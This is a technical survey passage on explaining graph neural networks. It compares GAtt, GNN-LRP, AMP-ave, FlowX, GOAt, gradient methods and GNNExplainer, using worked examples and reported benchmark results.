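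| Rule | Item scored | Score in the example | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | a→b | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Averaging | b→c | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Attention product | a | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Attention product | b | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Attention product | c | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Maximum flow | a | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Maximum flow | b | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Maximum flow | c | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| GAtt | a→b | 0.14 | 0.17 |
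| GAtt | b→c | 0.68 | 0.75 |

GAtt gives b→c almost five times the score of a→b. With equal attention weights, the ratio would still be four and a half, so nearly all of the contrast comes from the shape of the graph. Comparing each score with its equal-weight value helps show what the network learned.

### How GAtt performed

Shin and colleagues tested GAtt on seven real datasets: four citation networks (Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Arxiv) and three networks of university web pages (Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin). They trained GATs and GATv2s with two or three rounds and picked 100 target nodes at random from each dataset. For every edge that could affect a target, they set the edge's score before the softmax to zero and measured how far the network's confidence in its original prediction fell.

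They report the Pearson correlation between this fall and each edge's attribution. The correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. In a two-round GAT on Cora, GAtt's correlation was 0.847, compared with 0.176 for averaging and about zero for random scores. In GATs across all seven datasets and both depths, GAtt's correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.88, while the correlation for averaging ranged from 0.05 to 0.37.

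The results for GATv2 were far weaker. In a two-round GATv2 on Cora, the correlation was only 0.104 for GAtt and 0.012 for averaging. GAtt's highest correlation in any GATv2 was 0.27, and on Wisconsin with three rounds, random scores did slightly better than GAtt. Shin and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that GAT ranks senders in the same order for every receiver, which they think makes its weights more predictable. GAtt still beats averaging in most of these cases, but a correlation of 0.1 leaves almost all the variation in confidence unexplained.

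Rank correlations give another reason for caution. A few edges with very high scores and very large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even if scores and effects are unrelated for the other edges. For two-round GATs on Arxiv, the Pearson correlation was 0.78, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.26. For GATv2s on Pubmed, the Spearman correlation was slightly negative. GAtt is therefore better at identifying the few most influential edges than at ranking the rest.

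Shin and colleagues also recorded whether zeroing the score changed the predicted class. For this test they used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen edge that changed the prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen edge that did not. Perfect scores give 1 and random scores give about 0.5. On Cora with two rounds, GAtt reached 0.98 in GAT and 0.96 in GATv2, compared with 0.73 and 0.62 for averaging.

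These figures look much better for GATv2, but some of them probably depend on very few edges. In a two-round GATv2 on Pubmed, random scores had an AUROC of 0.13. If many edges had changed a prediction and many had not, random scores would be close to 0.5, so 0.13 suggests that only a handful of edges changed a prediction. GAtt's AUROC of 0.997 in the same network would then depend on those few edges.

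Using several heads also weakened the results. Shin and colleagues averaged the heads before applying GAtt. When they increased the number of heads from one to eight in three-round GATs, GAtt's correlation with the fall in confidence dropped from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora and from 0.85 to 0.60 on Pubmed. At every number of heads, GAtt still had a much higher correlation than averaging attention across rounds.

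For networks that classify a whole graph by adding up its nodes' states, they added up the GAtt scores across all targets. On MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the AUROC for changed predictions was 0.87 for GAtt and 0.47 for averaging. On a set of hospital contact networks, it was 0.60 for GAtt and 0.57 for averaging.

### What the ablation reveals about averaging

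To find out how much each part of GAtt contributes, Shin and colleagues tested two ablations (reduced versions of the method) in GATs. One adds up an edge's weights wherever the edge appears in the tree, without multiplying by the later weights. The other keeps the multiplication but averages over appearances instead of summing. The table gives the Pearson correlations with the fall in confidence.

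| Dataset and rounds | GAtt | Sum without later weights | Mean over appearances | Averaging over rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 2 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Cora, 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Citeseer, 2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Citeseer, 3 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Pubmed, 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Pubmed, 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

The full method did best in every row. Multiplying by later weights made more difference with three rounds than with two, as expected, because a message then travels further.

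In the two-round networks, an edge into the target appears in the tree once per round, so its plain sum is exactly twice its average. Any other edge appears only in round 1, so its plain sum is its round 1 weight. Apart from a factor of two, which doesn't affect a correlation, the two rules therefore differ only in that averaging includes the round 2 weights of edges that don't enter the target. Those weights cannot affect the prediction, because their messages arrive too late to reach the target. Leaving them out, as the plain sum does, raised the correlation on Cora from 0.18 to 0.77, and the multiplication added only 0.08 more, so including them accounts for most of averaging's failure there.

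Shin and colleagues did not run GAtt with equal weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 0.847 comes from the learned weights and how much from the structure of the tree. Edges near the target have more paths to it and would probably have larger effects even if attention were uniform. Jin and colleagues did run a control of this kind on their language models, giving every edge the same strength. It reproduced the ranking of one of their scores almost perfectly, with a correlation of at least 0.98, which showed that the score measured position.

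### Matching the marked edges

Shin and colleagues also tested three-round networks on two synthetic benchmarks whose designers had marked the correct edges. BA-Shapes attaches 80 small house-shaped groups of nodes to a random graph of 300 nodes, and the network predicts whether each node is in a house and, if so, its position there. The edges of the houses count as correct. In Infection, the network predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected node, and the edges on the shortest path between the two count as correct. AUROC is the probability that a correct edge ranks above an incorrect one.

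| Network and benchmark | GAtt | Averaging | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, BA-Shapes | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| GAT, Infection | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| GATv2, BA-Shapes | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| GATv2, Infection | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

On BA-Shapes the best method was FastDnX, which trains a simpler network to imitate the original and then explains the simpler one. GAtt was close behind and needs no extra training. On Infection with GATv2, averaging did worse than chance, while GAtt beat all seven explanation methods that don't rely on attention. Whether the same attention weights looked useless or informative thus depended on how they were combined. These results concern plausibility, though, and the networks may not have used the marked edges as the designers intended.

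### Does zeroing the raw score test the edge?

Shin and colleagues set the raw score to zero to avoid two problems. Deleting the edge may give the network a graph unlike any in its training data, and setting the attention weight to zero leaves the remaining weights adding up to less than one, which never happens in normal operation. But zeroing the raw score has two drawbacks that follow from the formulas. Shin and colleagues discuss neither drawback in the paper or its appendices, and no published experiment has measured how much they matter.

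Setting an edge's raw score to zero does not always lower its weight, because the weights depend only on the differences between raw scores. The three edges into paper A from the first section have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 and weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Setting the top score to zero lowers that edge's weight from 0.67 to 0.21. Subtracting 3 from every original score gives −1, −2 and −3 and leaves the weights unchanged, but setting the top score to zero then raises its weight from 0.67 to 0.84. GAtt would give the edge the same score in both cases, although the test weakens it in one and strengthens it in the other. An edge whose raw score is already zero would show no effect, however much the network depended on it.

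This might account for part of the gap between GAT and GATv2. GAT applies LeakyReLU just before the softmax, which keeps negative scores fairly close to zero, whereas GATv2 applies it earlier, so scores can fall far below zero. Recording the signs of the raw scores would be a quick check. Repeating the test with a very large negative number instead of zero would reduce the edge's weight to almost nothing, and the other weights would increase to make up the difference.

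The other drawback is that the test changes attention weights, which GAtt also uses to compute its scores. When an edge's weight changes in round 1, the weights in later rounds scale down the effect, and GAtt multiplies by those same weights. Some agreement between score and effect is therefore built in, more than if the test changed the words in a paper, for example. The agreement isn't guaranteed, because the effect also depends on what the messages contain, which GAtt doesn't use. The correlation of 0.85 shows that GAtt predicts the effect of adjusting attention in these networks, but it doesn't show how well GAtt predicts an edge's importance under other changes.

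### What all four rules leave out

None of the rules uses the content of the messages. Suppose B and C send messages to A with equal weights, but C's message is a list of numbers close to zero. Both edges get the same score in that round, although C's message barely changes A's state. A large message can also be irrelevant, if the classifier's output doesn't depend on the numbers it changes. One remedy is to multiply each weight by the size of the message. Jin and colleagues tried this with their single-route score on language models, and it worked about as well as plain attention on synthetic tasks and slightly worse on natural text. Size alone may not be enough, since it doesn't show whether a message supports the prediction or counts against it.

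The rules also leave out the nonlinear steps between rounds. Many networks apply a function that replaces every negative number in a state with zero. Suppose each state on the path is a single number, and in round 1 node b receives −3 from a, 1 from itself and 1 from c. The weighted sum is 0.7 × (−3) + 0.2 + 0.1 = −1.8, which the function turns into zero, so b sends nothing to c in round 2. The attention product for this path is still 0.14, which would mean that 0.14 of c's state came from a. Without the message from a, the sum would have been 0.3 and b would have passed that on. The message therefore blocked other information, and a positive share of c's input cannot properly describe that effect.

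All four rules treat the attention weights as fixed, but the network computes them from the node states. Jin and colleagues point out that rollout would equal a token's influence if attention stayed fixed and the influence were linear. On the path, changing a's initial state changes b's state after round 1. That changes the raw score of b→c in round 2, which changes how c divides its attention between b and itself. So a can affect c both by sending content through a weight and by changing that weight, and no combination of the recorded weights measures the effect of changing it.

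## Which methods trace the route of information between two nodes?

Edge scores can show which connections were busy without showing which route the information took. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a traffic jam. Roads from P and Q lead into a crossroads X, and roads from X lead to Y and Z. High scores on all four roads don't show whether the drivers from P are heading for Y and those from Q for Z, or the other way round, which a planner would need to know before building an overpass.

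Scoring each edge separately in each round doesn't distinguish the two cases, because both have the same two busy edges in round 1 and the same two in round 2. Yet a GNN can treat the cases differently. X sends the same list of numbers to Y and Z, but if one number counts cars and another counts bicycles, Y's update may use only the car count and Z's only the bicycle count. If the car count comes from P and the bicycle count from Q, the routes that matter are P→X→Y and Q→X→Z.

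Scoring each walk separately can show this difference, but there are many walks. If every node has four neighbours and a self-loop, three rounds give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 walks into one node. A graph of 100 such nodes has 12,500 walks, compared with 500 edges when self-loops and both directions are counted.

### Passing relevance back along walks

Schnake and colleagues' GNN-LRP gives every walk its own score. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique that divides a network's output among the numbers in the layer below, then divides each number's share, called its relevance, among the numbers in the next layer down, and so on to the input. Ordinary LRP adds up the relevance a node receives from all the nodes it sent messages to, then passes the total further back. GNN-LRP keeps these amounts separate, so each belongs to a single walk.

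Schnake and colleagues justify this with a Taylor expansion of the output in the edge coefficients. A network with $T$ rounds multiplies by an edge coefficient once per round, so the effect of one edge depends on the other edges along the route. If the network has no bias terms (constants added to the sums) and its only nonlinear step is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the terms with exactly $T$ coefficients account for the whole output.

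A basic version, GNN-GI, computes these terms by repeated differentiation. For a walk that ends K→L→M, with $f$ as the output and $\lambda$ as the coefficient of an edge in its round, the last two steps are

$$R_{LM} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \lambda_{LM}}\,\lambda_{LM}, \qquad R_{KLM} = \frac{\partial R_{LM}}{\partial \lambda_{KL}}\,\lambda_{KL}$$

and the calculation continues in the same way to the start of the walk. The scores no longer add up to the output if the network has biases, and gradients are noisy in deep networks. GNN-LRP therefore replaces each derivative with an LRP step. For a GCN with ReLU, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, give a rule that can be written as

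$$R_{u,i} = \sum_j \frac{c_{uv}\,h_{u,i}\,w^{\uparrow}_{ij}}{\sum_{k,i'} c_{kv}\,h_{k,i'}\,w^{\uparrow}_{i'j}}\;R_{v,j}$$

Here $R_{v,j}$ is the relevance of number $j$ in the receiver's state, and $R_{u,i}$ is the part of that relevance passed back to number $i$ in the sender's state. The fraction is the sender's share of everything that $v$ received. The parameter $w^{\uparrow}$ equals $w + \gamma\max(0, w)$, where $w$ is a learned network parameter and $\gamma$ is a setting of the method.

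A positive $\gamma$ keeps the shares from becoming extreme. If one sender contributes 3 and another −2.9, the total is 0.1, so with $\gamma = 0$ their shares are 30 and −29. With $\gamma = 3$, the positive contribution becomes 12 (assuming it comes from a positive parameter), and the shares are 1.32 and −0.32. Schnake and colleagues recommend lowering $\gamma$ steadily from 3 to 0 over the layers.

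We can apply the rule to the path a–b–c with the same weights as before. Suppose each state is one number, initially 3 for a and 1 for b and c, and each update only adds the weighted messages. After round 1, b has 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.4 and c has 1. After round 2, c has 0.2 × 2.4 + 0.8 = 1.28. Going backwards, 0.48 of this belongs to b's message and 0.8 to c's own state. Each amount then divides again among the round 1 messages:

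| Walk | Product of the weights | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| a→b→c | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| b→b→c | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| c→b→c | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| b→c→c | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| c→c→c | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The relevances add up to 1.28. The walk from a accounts for a third of the output, compared with 14% in the attention product, because relevance reflects the larger number that a sent. The table also shows that b influenced c almost entirely through the message it sent in round 1.

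GNN-LRP needs the graph, the trained parameters and the states from one run, but not attention weights, since $c_{uv}$ can be any edge coefficient. If the rule above were applied to a GAT with the attention weights as $c_{uv}$, it would treat those weights as fixed and assign a node no relevance for its effect on them. Schnake and colleagues used the method on a sentiment classifier for sentences, a network that predicts the electronic properties of molecules, and an image classifier that they treated as a GNN on a grid of pixels.

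### Finding the top walks without scoring them all

Scoring every walk soon becomes impractical as graphs grow. Xiong and colleagues timed an exhaustive GNN-LRP search at 16 seconds on a small synthetic graph. For a four-round network on a graph of 1,000 nodes, they estimated over 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years.

Their alternative uses a shortcut, which is easiest to see when each state is one number and nothing is negative. A walk's score is then a product with one factor per round, so the best continuation from a node doesn't depend on how the walk reached it. The search can work backwards from the output and store only the best continuation at each node. With five edges per node and three rounds, that takes 15 comparisons per node instead of scoring 125 walks.

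In practice, a node's state contains many numbers. The shortcut still works exactly for walks that follow a single number at each node, provided the search ranks them by absolute value to handle negative factors. But the relevance of a walk between nodes is a sum over all the numbers along the way, so the best continuation can depend on where the information came from. Xiong and colleagues propose an approximate search, AMP-ave, which ignores this dependence and keeps the continuation with the largest total relevance.

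The crossroads example shows how that can fail. Suppose X's state counts 3 cars, all from P, and 4 bicycles, two from each of two other roads. Y passes on only the cars, and Z only the bicycles. AMP-ave continues from X to Z because 4 is more than 3. It returns a bicycle route worth 2, although the best walk, P→X→Y, is worth 3.

To find further walks, AMP-ave sorts the remaining ones by the layer at which they first depart from the best walk, and searches each group in the same way. The time for the top $K$ walks grows as

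$$L N^2 d^2 + K L^2 N d$$

for $L$ rounds, $N$ nodes and $d$ numbers per state. ($K$ here includes any walks with negative relevance that the search has to discard.) Xiong and colleagues compared AMP-ave with exhaustive search on ten graphs from each of four datasets. It was generally accurate when $\gamma$ was at least 0.2 and inaccurate when $\gamma$ was 0.

The main experiment simulated an epidemic among 1,000 people over four steps. A four-round GCN predicted who would be infected with 82.5% accuracy, close to the 83.1% of a predictor built with knowledge of how the simulation worked. The top five walks included the true chain of infection 94% of the time, and AMP-ave did much better than two methods that assembled walks from high-scoring edges. It took 0.14 seconds to find the top walk, 1.2 seconds for the top 25 and 86 seconds for the top 1,000.

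A picture of the top walks leaves out the evidence against a prediction. For one molecule that causes mutations, the top ten walks covered a nitrogen group and the carbon ring attached to it. The full set of walks also showed that carbons on the other side of the molecule counted against the prediction. For questions about a region of the graph instead of individual routes, *Efficient Computation of Higher-Order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2022) shows how to add up the scores of all the walks inside that region in time proportional to the number of rounds.

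*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) presents a search for walks between nodes and describes it as exact. On a similar infection benchmark, the search recovered 99.07% of the marked paths in about the same time as AMP-ave, which recovered 91.12%. However, the comparison used plain gradients, which are equivalent to LRP with $\gamma = 0$, the setting in which Xiong and colleagues had already found AMP-ave inaccurate.

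The claim of exactness also seems too strong. The published algorithm stores only one continuation per node, the one that contributes most given the node's whole state. At the crossroads it would therefore continue to Z and miss the best walk, as AMP-ave does. This doesn't change the measured improvement, but the method is an approximation whenever states hold several numbers.

### FlowX

Gui and colleagues object to GNN-LRP because it is based on multiplying gradients by inputs. They cite earlier tests in which such scores changed little when the network's parameters were randomised. Their method, FlowX, removes parts of the network and measures the effect on the output. They call an edge in a particular round a message carrier and a walk a message flow.

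FlowX borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players. Each flow $F$ is a player and the winnings are the network's prediction score $f$. The value of a flow is

$$\phi(F) = \sum_{P} \frac{|P|!\,(n-|P|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(P \cup \{F\}) - f(P)\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of flows and $P$ ranges over all sets of the other flows. This is the average amount that $F$ adds when the flows join in random order.

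FlowX cannot apply the formula directly because flows share carriers, and blocking a carrier stops every flow that uses it. It therefore blocks the carriers one at a time in random order and divides each change in the output equally among the flows that were just stopped. By default, it does this for 50 orders, and every flow gets one score per order.

Equal division blurs the differences between walks, because a weak walk gains credit when it shares a carrier with a strong one. On the path, blocking b→c in round 2 first cuts three walks and lowers the output by 0.48, so each gets 0.16. Blocking the carrier a→b first cuts only a→b→c, which gets its full 0.42. Averaged over all possible orders, the scores are 0.32 for a→b→c, 0.09 for b→b→c and 0.07 for c→b→c, although the walks contribute 0.42, 0.04 and 0.02.

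FlowX starts from these averages and also records how many carriers it had already blocked when it cut each flow, since a change measured in a nearly intact network may mean something different from one measured after most carriers are blocked. It then learns one weight for each position in the blocking order and uses it for all flows. The FlowX-nec version trains these weights so that removing the high-scoring carriers changes the prediction, while the FlowX-suf version trains them so that keeping only those carriers preserves it.

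The computing resources required depend on the number of carriers as well as the number of flows. The graph of 100 nodes above has 1,500 carriers in three rounds, so 50 orders require 75,000 runs of the network. A graphics processor can do many of these runs at once, but the method also has to store scores for 12,500 flows. It doesn't need attention weights, and Gui and colleagues tested it on GCNs and GINs.

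The evaluation covered nine datasets and ten other explanation methods. Removing the top edges chosen by FlowX-nec lowered the predicted probability more than removing those chosen by any other method, whatever share of the edges the explanation kept. FlowX-suf preserved the prediction better than most methods on nearly all datasets. The exception was a set of movie-review sentences, where one or two words are often enough for a prediction and RC-Explainer did better.

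To test whether scoring flows is itself better than scoring edges, Gui and colleagues trained a variant, FlowMask, with the same objective as GNNExplainer but one learned score per flow. FlowMask clearly beat GNNExplainer on seven of the nine datasets in the test that removes the important edges, and on six in the test that keeps them. But FlowMask can also give an edge different scores in different rounds, which GNNExplainer cannot, and this alone might explain the improvement. A version of GNNExplainer with a separate mask for each round would have been a closer comparison, but the ten baselines did not include one.

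A further test used synthetic traffic maps with 20 nodes and 19 roads. It measured the share of flows or edges each method had to select to cover all the true traffic routes. Flow-based methods did best, but the measure favours them because a map has many more flows than edges. If the true routes use 6 of the 38 directed edges, even a perfect edge ranking has to select 16% of the edges. With three rounds and self-loops, the same map has at least 480 flows, so if three flows cover the routes, a perfect flow ranking selects less than 1% of the flows.

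### Turning route scores into edge scores

Most comparisons need one score per edge, which means merging the route scores again. FlowX gives each carrier the sum of the scores of all flows that cross it, so a flow through three rounds counts in full three times, once per carrier. On the path, the relevance of a→b→c would add 0.42 to a→b in round 1 and 0.42 to b→c in round 2.

GOAt, the method of Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *GOAt*, divides the score instead. It writes the output as a sum of products, each containing the edges along one walk, and splits each product equally among its factors. Their example is an output of

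$$10A_{11}A_{12}A_{23} + 8A_{11}A_{13}A_{33} + 11A_{12}A_{21}A_{13}$$

where each $A$ is 1 if an edge is present and 0 if it is not. Edge $A_{11}$ gets a third of 10 and a third of 8, which makes 6. The argument for equal division is that removing any one factor makes the whole product zero.

With ReLU, each product also contains factors that record which numbers ReLU let through. GOAt gives these factors shares too, then splits those shares equally among all the inputs that could have affected them. This is a rough approximation, because some inputs may have mattered much more than others. GOAt needs neither training nor gradients, though someone has to work out the expansion for each type of network. Lu and colleagues tested it on GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE, so it doesn't require attention either. He and colleagues show that, before the adjustments for ReLU and biases, GOAt's edge scores are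 sums of GNN-GI walk scores, each divided by the number of distinct factors in the product.

### Scoring each edge in each round

There are far fewer carriers than walks, and some methods score the carriers directly. GraphMask, by Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, learns a gate for each one. According to Xiong and colleagues, a small one-layer network predicts, for each edge in each round, whether removing it would leave the output almost unchanged. The open gates in successive rounds show where information could have travelled, but at the crossroads all four gates would be open in both cases. Xiong and colleagues left GraphMask out of their comparison because it was several orders of magnitude slower than AMP-ave.

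Gradients are much cheaper, since one backward pass gives a score for every edge in every round. In *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki, 2021), the score for the edge between $v$ and $w$ in round $t$ is

$$S^{(t)}_{vw} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial (W h_v^{(t-1)})_k} + \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial (W h_w^{(t-1)})_k}$$

where $y$ is the output and $W h_v$ is the message that $v$ sends. But $v$ sends the same message to all its neighbours, so the first sum is the same for all of $v$'s edges. The formula in effect scores nodes and adds the scores of the two ends. It can also cancel, since derivatives of 2 and −2 add up to zero.

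The results were mixed. On BA-Shapes, the gradient score placed 91% of the marked house edges among the top-scoring ones, compared with 87% for GNNExplainer. The second test was to find the bonds that make a molecule aromatic, with the benzene ring's bonds as the correct answer. The gradient score found 62% of them, GNNExplainer 44% and random scores 36%. Removing edges one at a time found 90%, and the best method, which fitted a linear model to the effects of weakening many edges at once, found 99%. Kasanishi and colleagues don't say how they merged the scores from different rounds into one ranking.

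He and colleagues avoid the problem of shared messages by differentiating with respect to a multiplier $\omega$ on a single edge in a single round:

$$C^{(l)}_{uv} = \frac{\partial z}{\partial \omega^{(l)}_{uv}} = \frac{\partial z}{\partial h_v^{(l)}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_v^{(l)}}{\partial h_u^{(l-1)}}\cdot h_u^{(l-1)}$$

The factors, from right to left, are the sender's state, the receiver's response to that state, and the response of the output $z$ to the receiver. For b→c in round 2 on the path, the score is 1 × 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.48, equal to the total relevance of the three walks that use this carrier.

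They prove that in a linear network this score equals the change in the output when the edge is removed from that round alone, because the output is a constant plus a term proportional to what any one carrier delivers. An edge's scores from different rounds don't add up to the effect of removing it from all of them. The self-loop at c scores 0.32 in round 1 and 0.8 in round 2, yet removing it from both rounds lowers the output by only 0.8, because the walk c→c→c crosses it twice.

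ReLU breaks the equality. In the earlier example where a sends b a value of −3, b's sum is −1.8 and ReLU turns it into zero. A slightly different message would still leave the sum negative, so the gradient for a→b is zero, but removing the message would raise b's state from zero to 0.3 and c's final state by 0.06. He and colleagues recover the linear result on average by assuming every ReLU unit is active independently and with the same probability. Trained networks may not satisfy this assumption, but in their experiments the per-round gradients still closely resembled the effects of per-round removal.

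### Sensitivity of one node to another

Another way to measure influence is to ask how much the target's final state would change if the source's initial state changed slightly. This sensitivity is a derivative, and He and colleagues use the chain rule to write it as a sum over the walks from source $s$ to target $t$:

$$\frac{\partial h_t^{(L)}}{\partial h_s^{(0)}} = \sum_{\text{walks } s \to t}\ \prod_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\partial h_{j_l}^{(l)}}{\partial h_{j_{l-1}}^{(l-1)}}$$

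where $j_0, \dots, j_L$ are the nodes on the walk. On the path, c's sensitivity to a is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, the same as the attention product. In a real network the two differ, because each factor also includes the learned parameters and the effect of ReLU. In a GAT, the derivative also includes the way a node's state changes the attention weights.

The derivative adds up the contributions of all walks, so it can't be used to tell which walk mattered. If two walks contribute 0.5 and −0.5, the sensitivity is zero even though information arrived by both. The derivative also doesn't measure how much the source sent. In the linear example, c's sensitivity to a is 0.14 whether a's state is 3 or 0.01. Like any derivative, it describes small changes, so the sensitivity to a source can be zero even when the source's message is blocking something else, like the −3 above.

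A state with 32 numbers needs 32 backward passes, and the result for one pair of nodes is a grid of derivatives instead of a single score. Summing their absolute values can reduce the grid to one score, but this gives equal importance to numbers that the classifier may ignore. Differentiating the score of one class avoids this problem and needs only one pass. He and colleagues use the formula to analyse other methods and do not test sensitivity as an explanation in its own right.

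### One mask for all rounds

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer usually learn one score per edge and apply it in every round. In the notation of He and colleagues, GNNExplainer looks for the mask $\Omega$, with a value $\omega_{uv}$ between 0 and 1 for each edge, that minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(Y, \Phi(G_\Omega)\big) + \alpha\,\lVert\Omega\rVert_1 + \beta H(\Omega)$$

The first term is small when the masked network $\Phi(G_\Omega)$ still favours the original prediction $Y$. The other two terms penalize a large total and intermediate values.

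Because the mask gives the edge b–c one value for both rounds, it cannot separate b's two messages to c or show whether either contained information from a. The search is also slow because every step runs the network forwards and backwards. Xiong and colleagues measured 61 seconds for GNNExplainer on the 1,000-person epidemic.

Most of PGExplainer's computation goes into training the second model that predicts its masks. It can then produce a mask for a new graph without a separate search. Its scores have the same limits as GNNExplainer's when one mask covers all rounds.

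| Method | Scores | Separates rounds | Separates routes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-LRP | walks | yes | yes | a calculation for every walk |
| AMP-ave | top walks | yes | yes | one search, plus more for each extra walk |
| FlowX | walks, then edges | yes | partly | thousands of runs of the network |
| GraphMask | edges in each round | yes | no | training a small network |
| Per-round gradients | edges in each round | yes | no | one backward pass |
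| Sensitivity | pairs of nodes | no | no | one backward pass per number in the state |
| GNNExplainer | edges | no | no | a new search for every prediction |
| PGExplainer | edges | no | no | training a second model |

None of these methods requires attention weights, so when a network has them, comparing the weights with a score from one of these methods is more informative than comparing two scores derived from attention, such as GAtt and the attention product.

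### What the edge-gradient analysis proves

He and colleagues also prove that, in a linear network with one round, the best explanation GNNExplainer's search can reach consists of exactly those edges whose messages raise the score of the predicted class. If three edges contribute 5, 0.1 and −3, the ideal mask without penalties is 1, 1 and 0, which doesn't show that the first edge contributed fifty times as much as the second.

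For deeper networks, the result holds if increasing an edge's mask value always raises or always lowers the score. The best value is then 1 for edges that raise the score and 0 for edges that lower it, so GNNExplainer's mask values depend on the sign of the gradient but not its size. Irrelevant edges also get 0, the same as edges that count against the prediction, because the penalty on the total mask value pushes the irrelevant ones down.

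An experiment with coloured nodes confirmed this. A one-round network predicted whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours, and most of the 2,000 nodes in each graph were grey and therefore irrelevant. He and colleagues compared GNNExplainer's masks with a rule that scores edges 1 if their gradient is above a small positive cut-off and others 0. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional, was 0.998. They also ran GNNExplainer with the opposite class as its target, so that it kept the evidence against the original prediction. Subtracting those masks from the original ones gave scores with a cosine similarity of 0.974 to the gradients themselves.

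In a four-round network on the infection benchmark, the similarity between GNNExplainer and the rule fell to 0.85. This is weaker support than it sounds, because lists of non-negative numbers tend to be similar even by chance. The rule's similarity to scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would be about 0.87 if all the gradients were positive and about 0.61 if half were.

He and colleagues tested how often their condition holds by lowering each edge's mask value from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and checking whether its gradient changed sign. They did this for GCN, GATv2 and GIN networks with one to five rounds. The gradient changed sign for only a small percentage of edges in node classification but for almost all edges in graph classification, so the result cannot be applied directly to graph classification. GNNExplainer's masks still resembled the rule in many of the graph classification networks.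 He and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the sign changes go in a direction that GNNExplainer's penalties reinforce.

The analysis treats edges one at a time, so it may miss pairs of edges that matter only together. It also doesn't cover PGExplainer, which has a similar objective but uses a second model to predict the edge masks. That model shares its parameters across many edges, so it may be unable to give each edge its best mask value.

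## Do the methods recover a computation that is already known?

Nobody knows what a network trained on real data computes, so nobody can check whether an interpretation of its computation is correct. Researchers can make this check possible by using a task with a known solution, such as one that depends on a few chosen nodes or one that a textbook algorithm solves, and comparing the interpretation with that solution.

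A match with the known rule is still only indirect evidence that a method has recovered the network's computation, because the network may have solved the task another way, as may have happened on GAtt's Infection benchmark. Researchers can reduce this doubt by limiting the solutions available to the network, or by testing the parts that a method identifies as important. These tasks have clear rules and few relevant nodes, so failure on them counts against a method, but a method that succeeds may still fail on graphs of molecules or citations.

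### Rings with one special node

The ring task that Seiffarth drew layer by layer is called RingTransfer3. The 16 nodes of each ring have the labels 0 to 15. Let x be the label opposite node 0, eight steps away, and let y and z be the labels four steps from node 0 on either side. The four classes depend on whether x is even and whether y + z is even. For example, a ring with x = 6, y = 3 and z = 8 belongs to the class where x is even and y + z is odd.

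ShareGNN averaged 99.9% accuracy on this task, and the trained network that Seiffarth drew reached 99.4%. Four standard GNNs scored between 26% and 37%, where guessing would give 25%. But ShareGNN had a large advantage because Seiffarth had fixed the distances in advance, at 8 for the first layer and 4 for the second.

The trained weights did reflect the importance of node 0. Each layer has 240 message weights, one for every ordered pair of different labels, and the design treats all labels alike. In both layers, the largest weights were on pairs that include node 0. Only an eighth of the messages in each layer involve such pairs, so this is a real but modest recovery.

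The thick lines in the drawing correctly show that node 0 matters, but the order of the computation has to come from the formula. Node 0 can't collect x in the first layer and add y and z in the second, though the drawing is easy to read that way. The second layer has no self-loops, so node 0 keeps nothing from the first, and anything it received about x can reach the output only through the nodes labelled y and z. Those two nodes are opposite each other, so they exchange messages in the first layer, and what they then send to node 0 depends only on y and z.

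Several features make these weights unusually easy to interpret. Each node's state is a single number that starts at 1, so labels affect the result only by selecting weights. Unlike attention weights, the message weights do not change with the states. Only two walks end at node 0, whereas a GAT would need eight rounds to carry a message eight steps, and with self-loops 6,561 walks would end at that node.

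Seiffarth intended this kind of design. *Rule Based Learning with Dynamic (Graph) Neural Networks* (Seiffarth, 2024) describes RuleGNN, the predecessor of ShareGNN, which uses rules based on expert knowledge to decide where the learned parameters go. The paper presents its synthetic tasks as demonstrations of how to build in such knowledge. Without a rule that narrows the choice, the weights become much harder to survey. On one set of molecules, the best ShareGNN had 925,878 message weights, more than half of which applied only once in the whole dataset.

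The network had more to learn in the Snowflakes task. Each graph is a ring with a small graph attached to every ring node, and the class depends on which of four types is attached to the one marked node. Seiffarth again fixed the distances, but did not tell the network which attached graph to use. In the drawn examples, the largest weights picked out the graph attached to the marked node, and the average accuracy was 98%.

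### Attention that had to find the right nodes

An earlier check of attention was less encouraging. In *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019) studied attention on nodes instead of edges. Their networks give each node a weight, multiply the node's state by that weight, and drop nodes with low weights.

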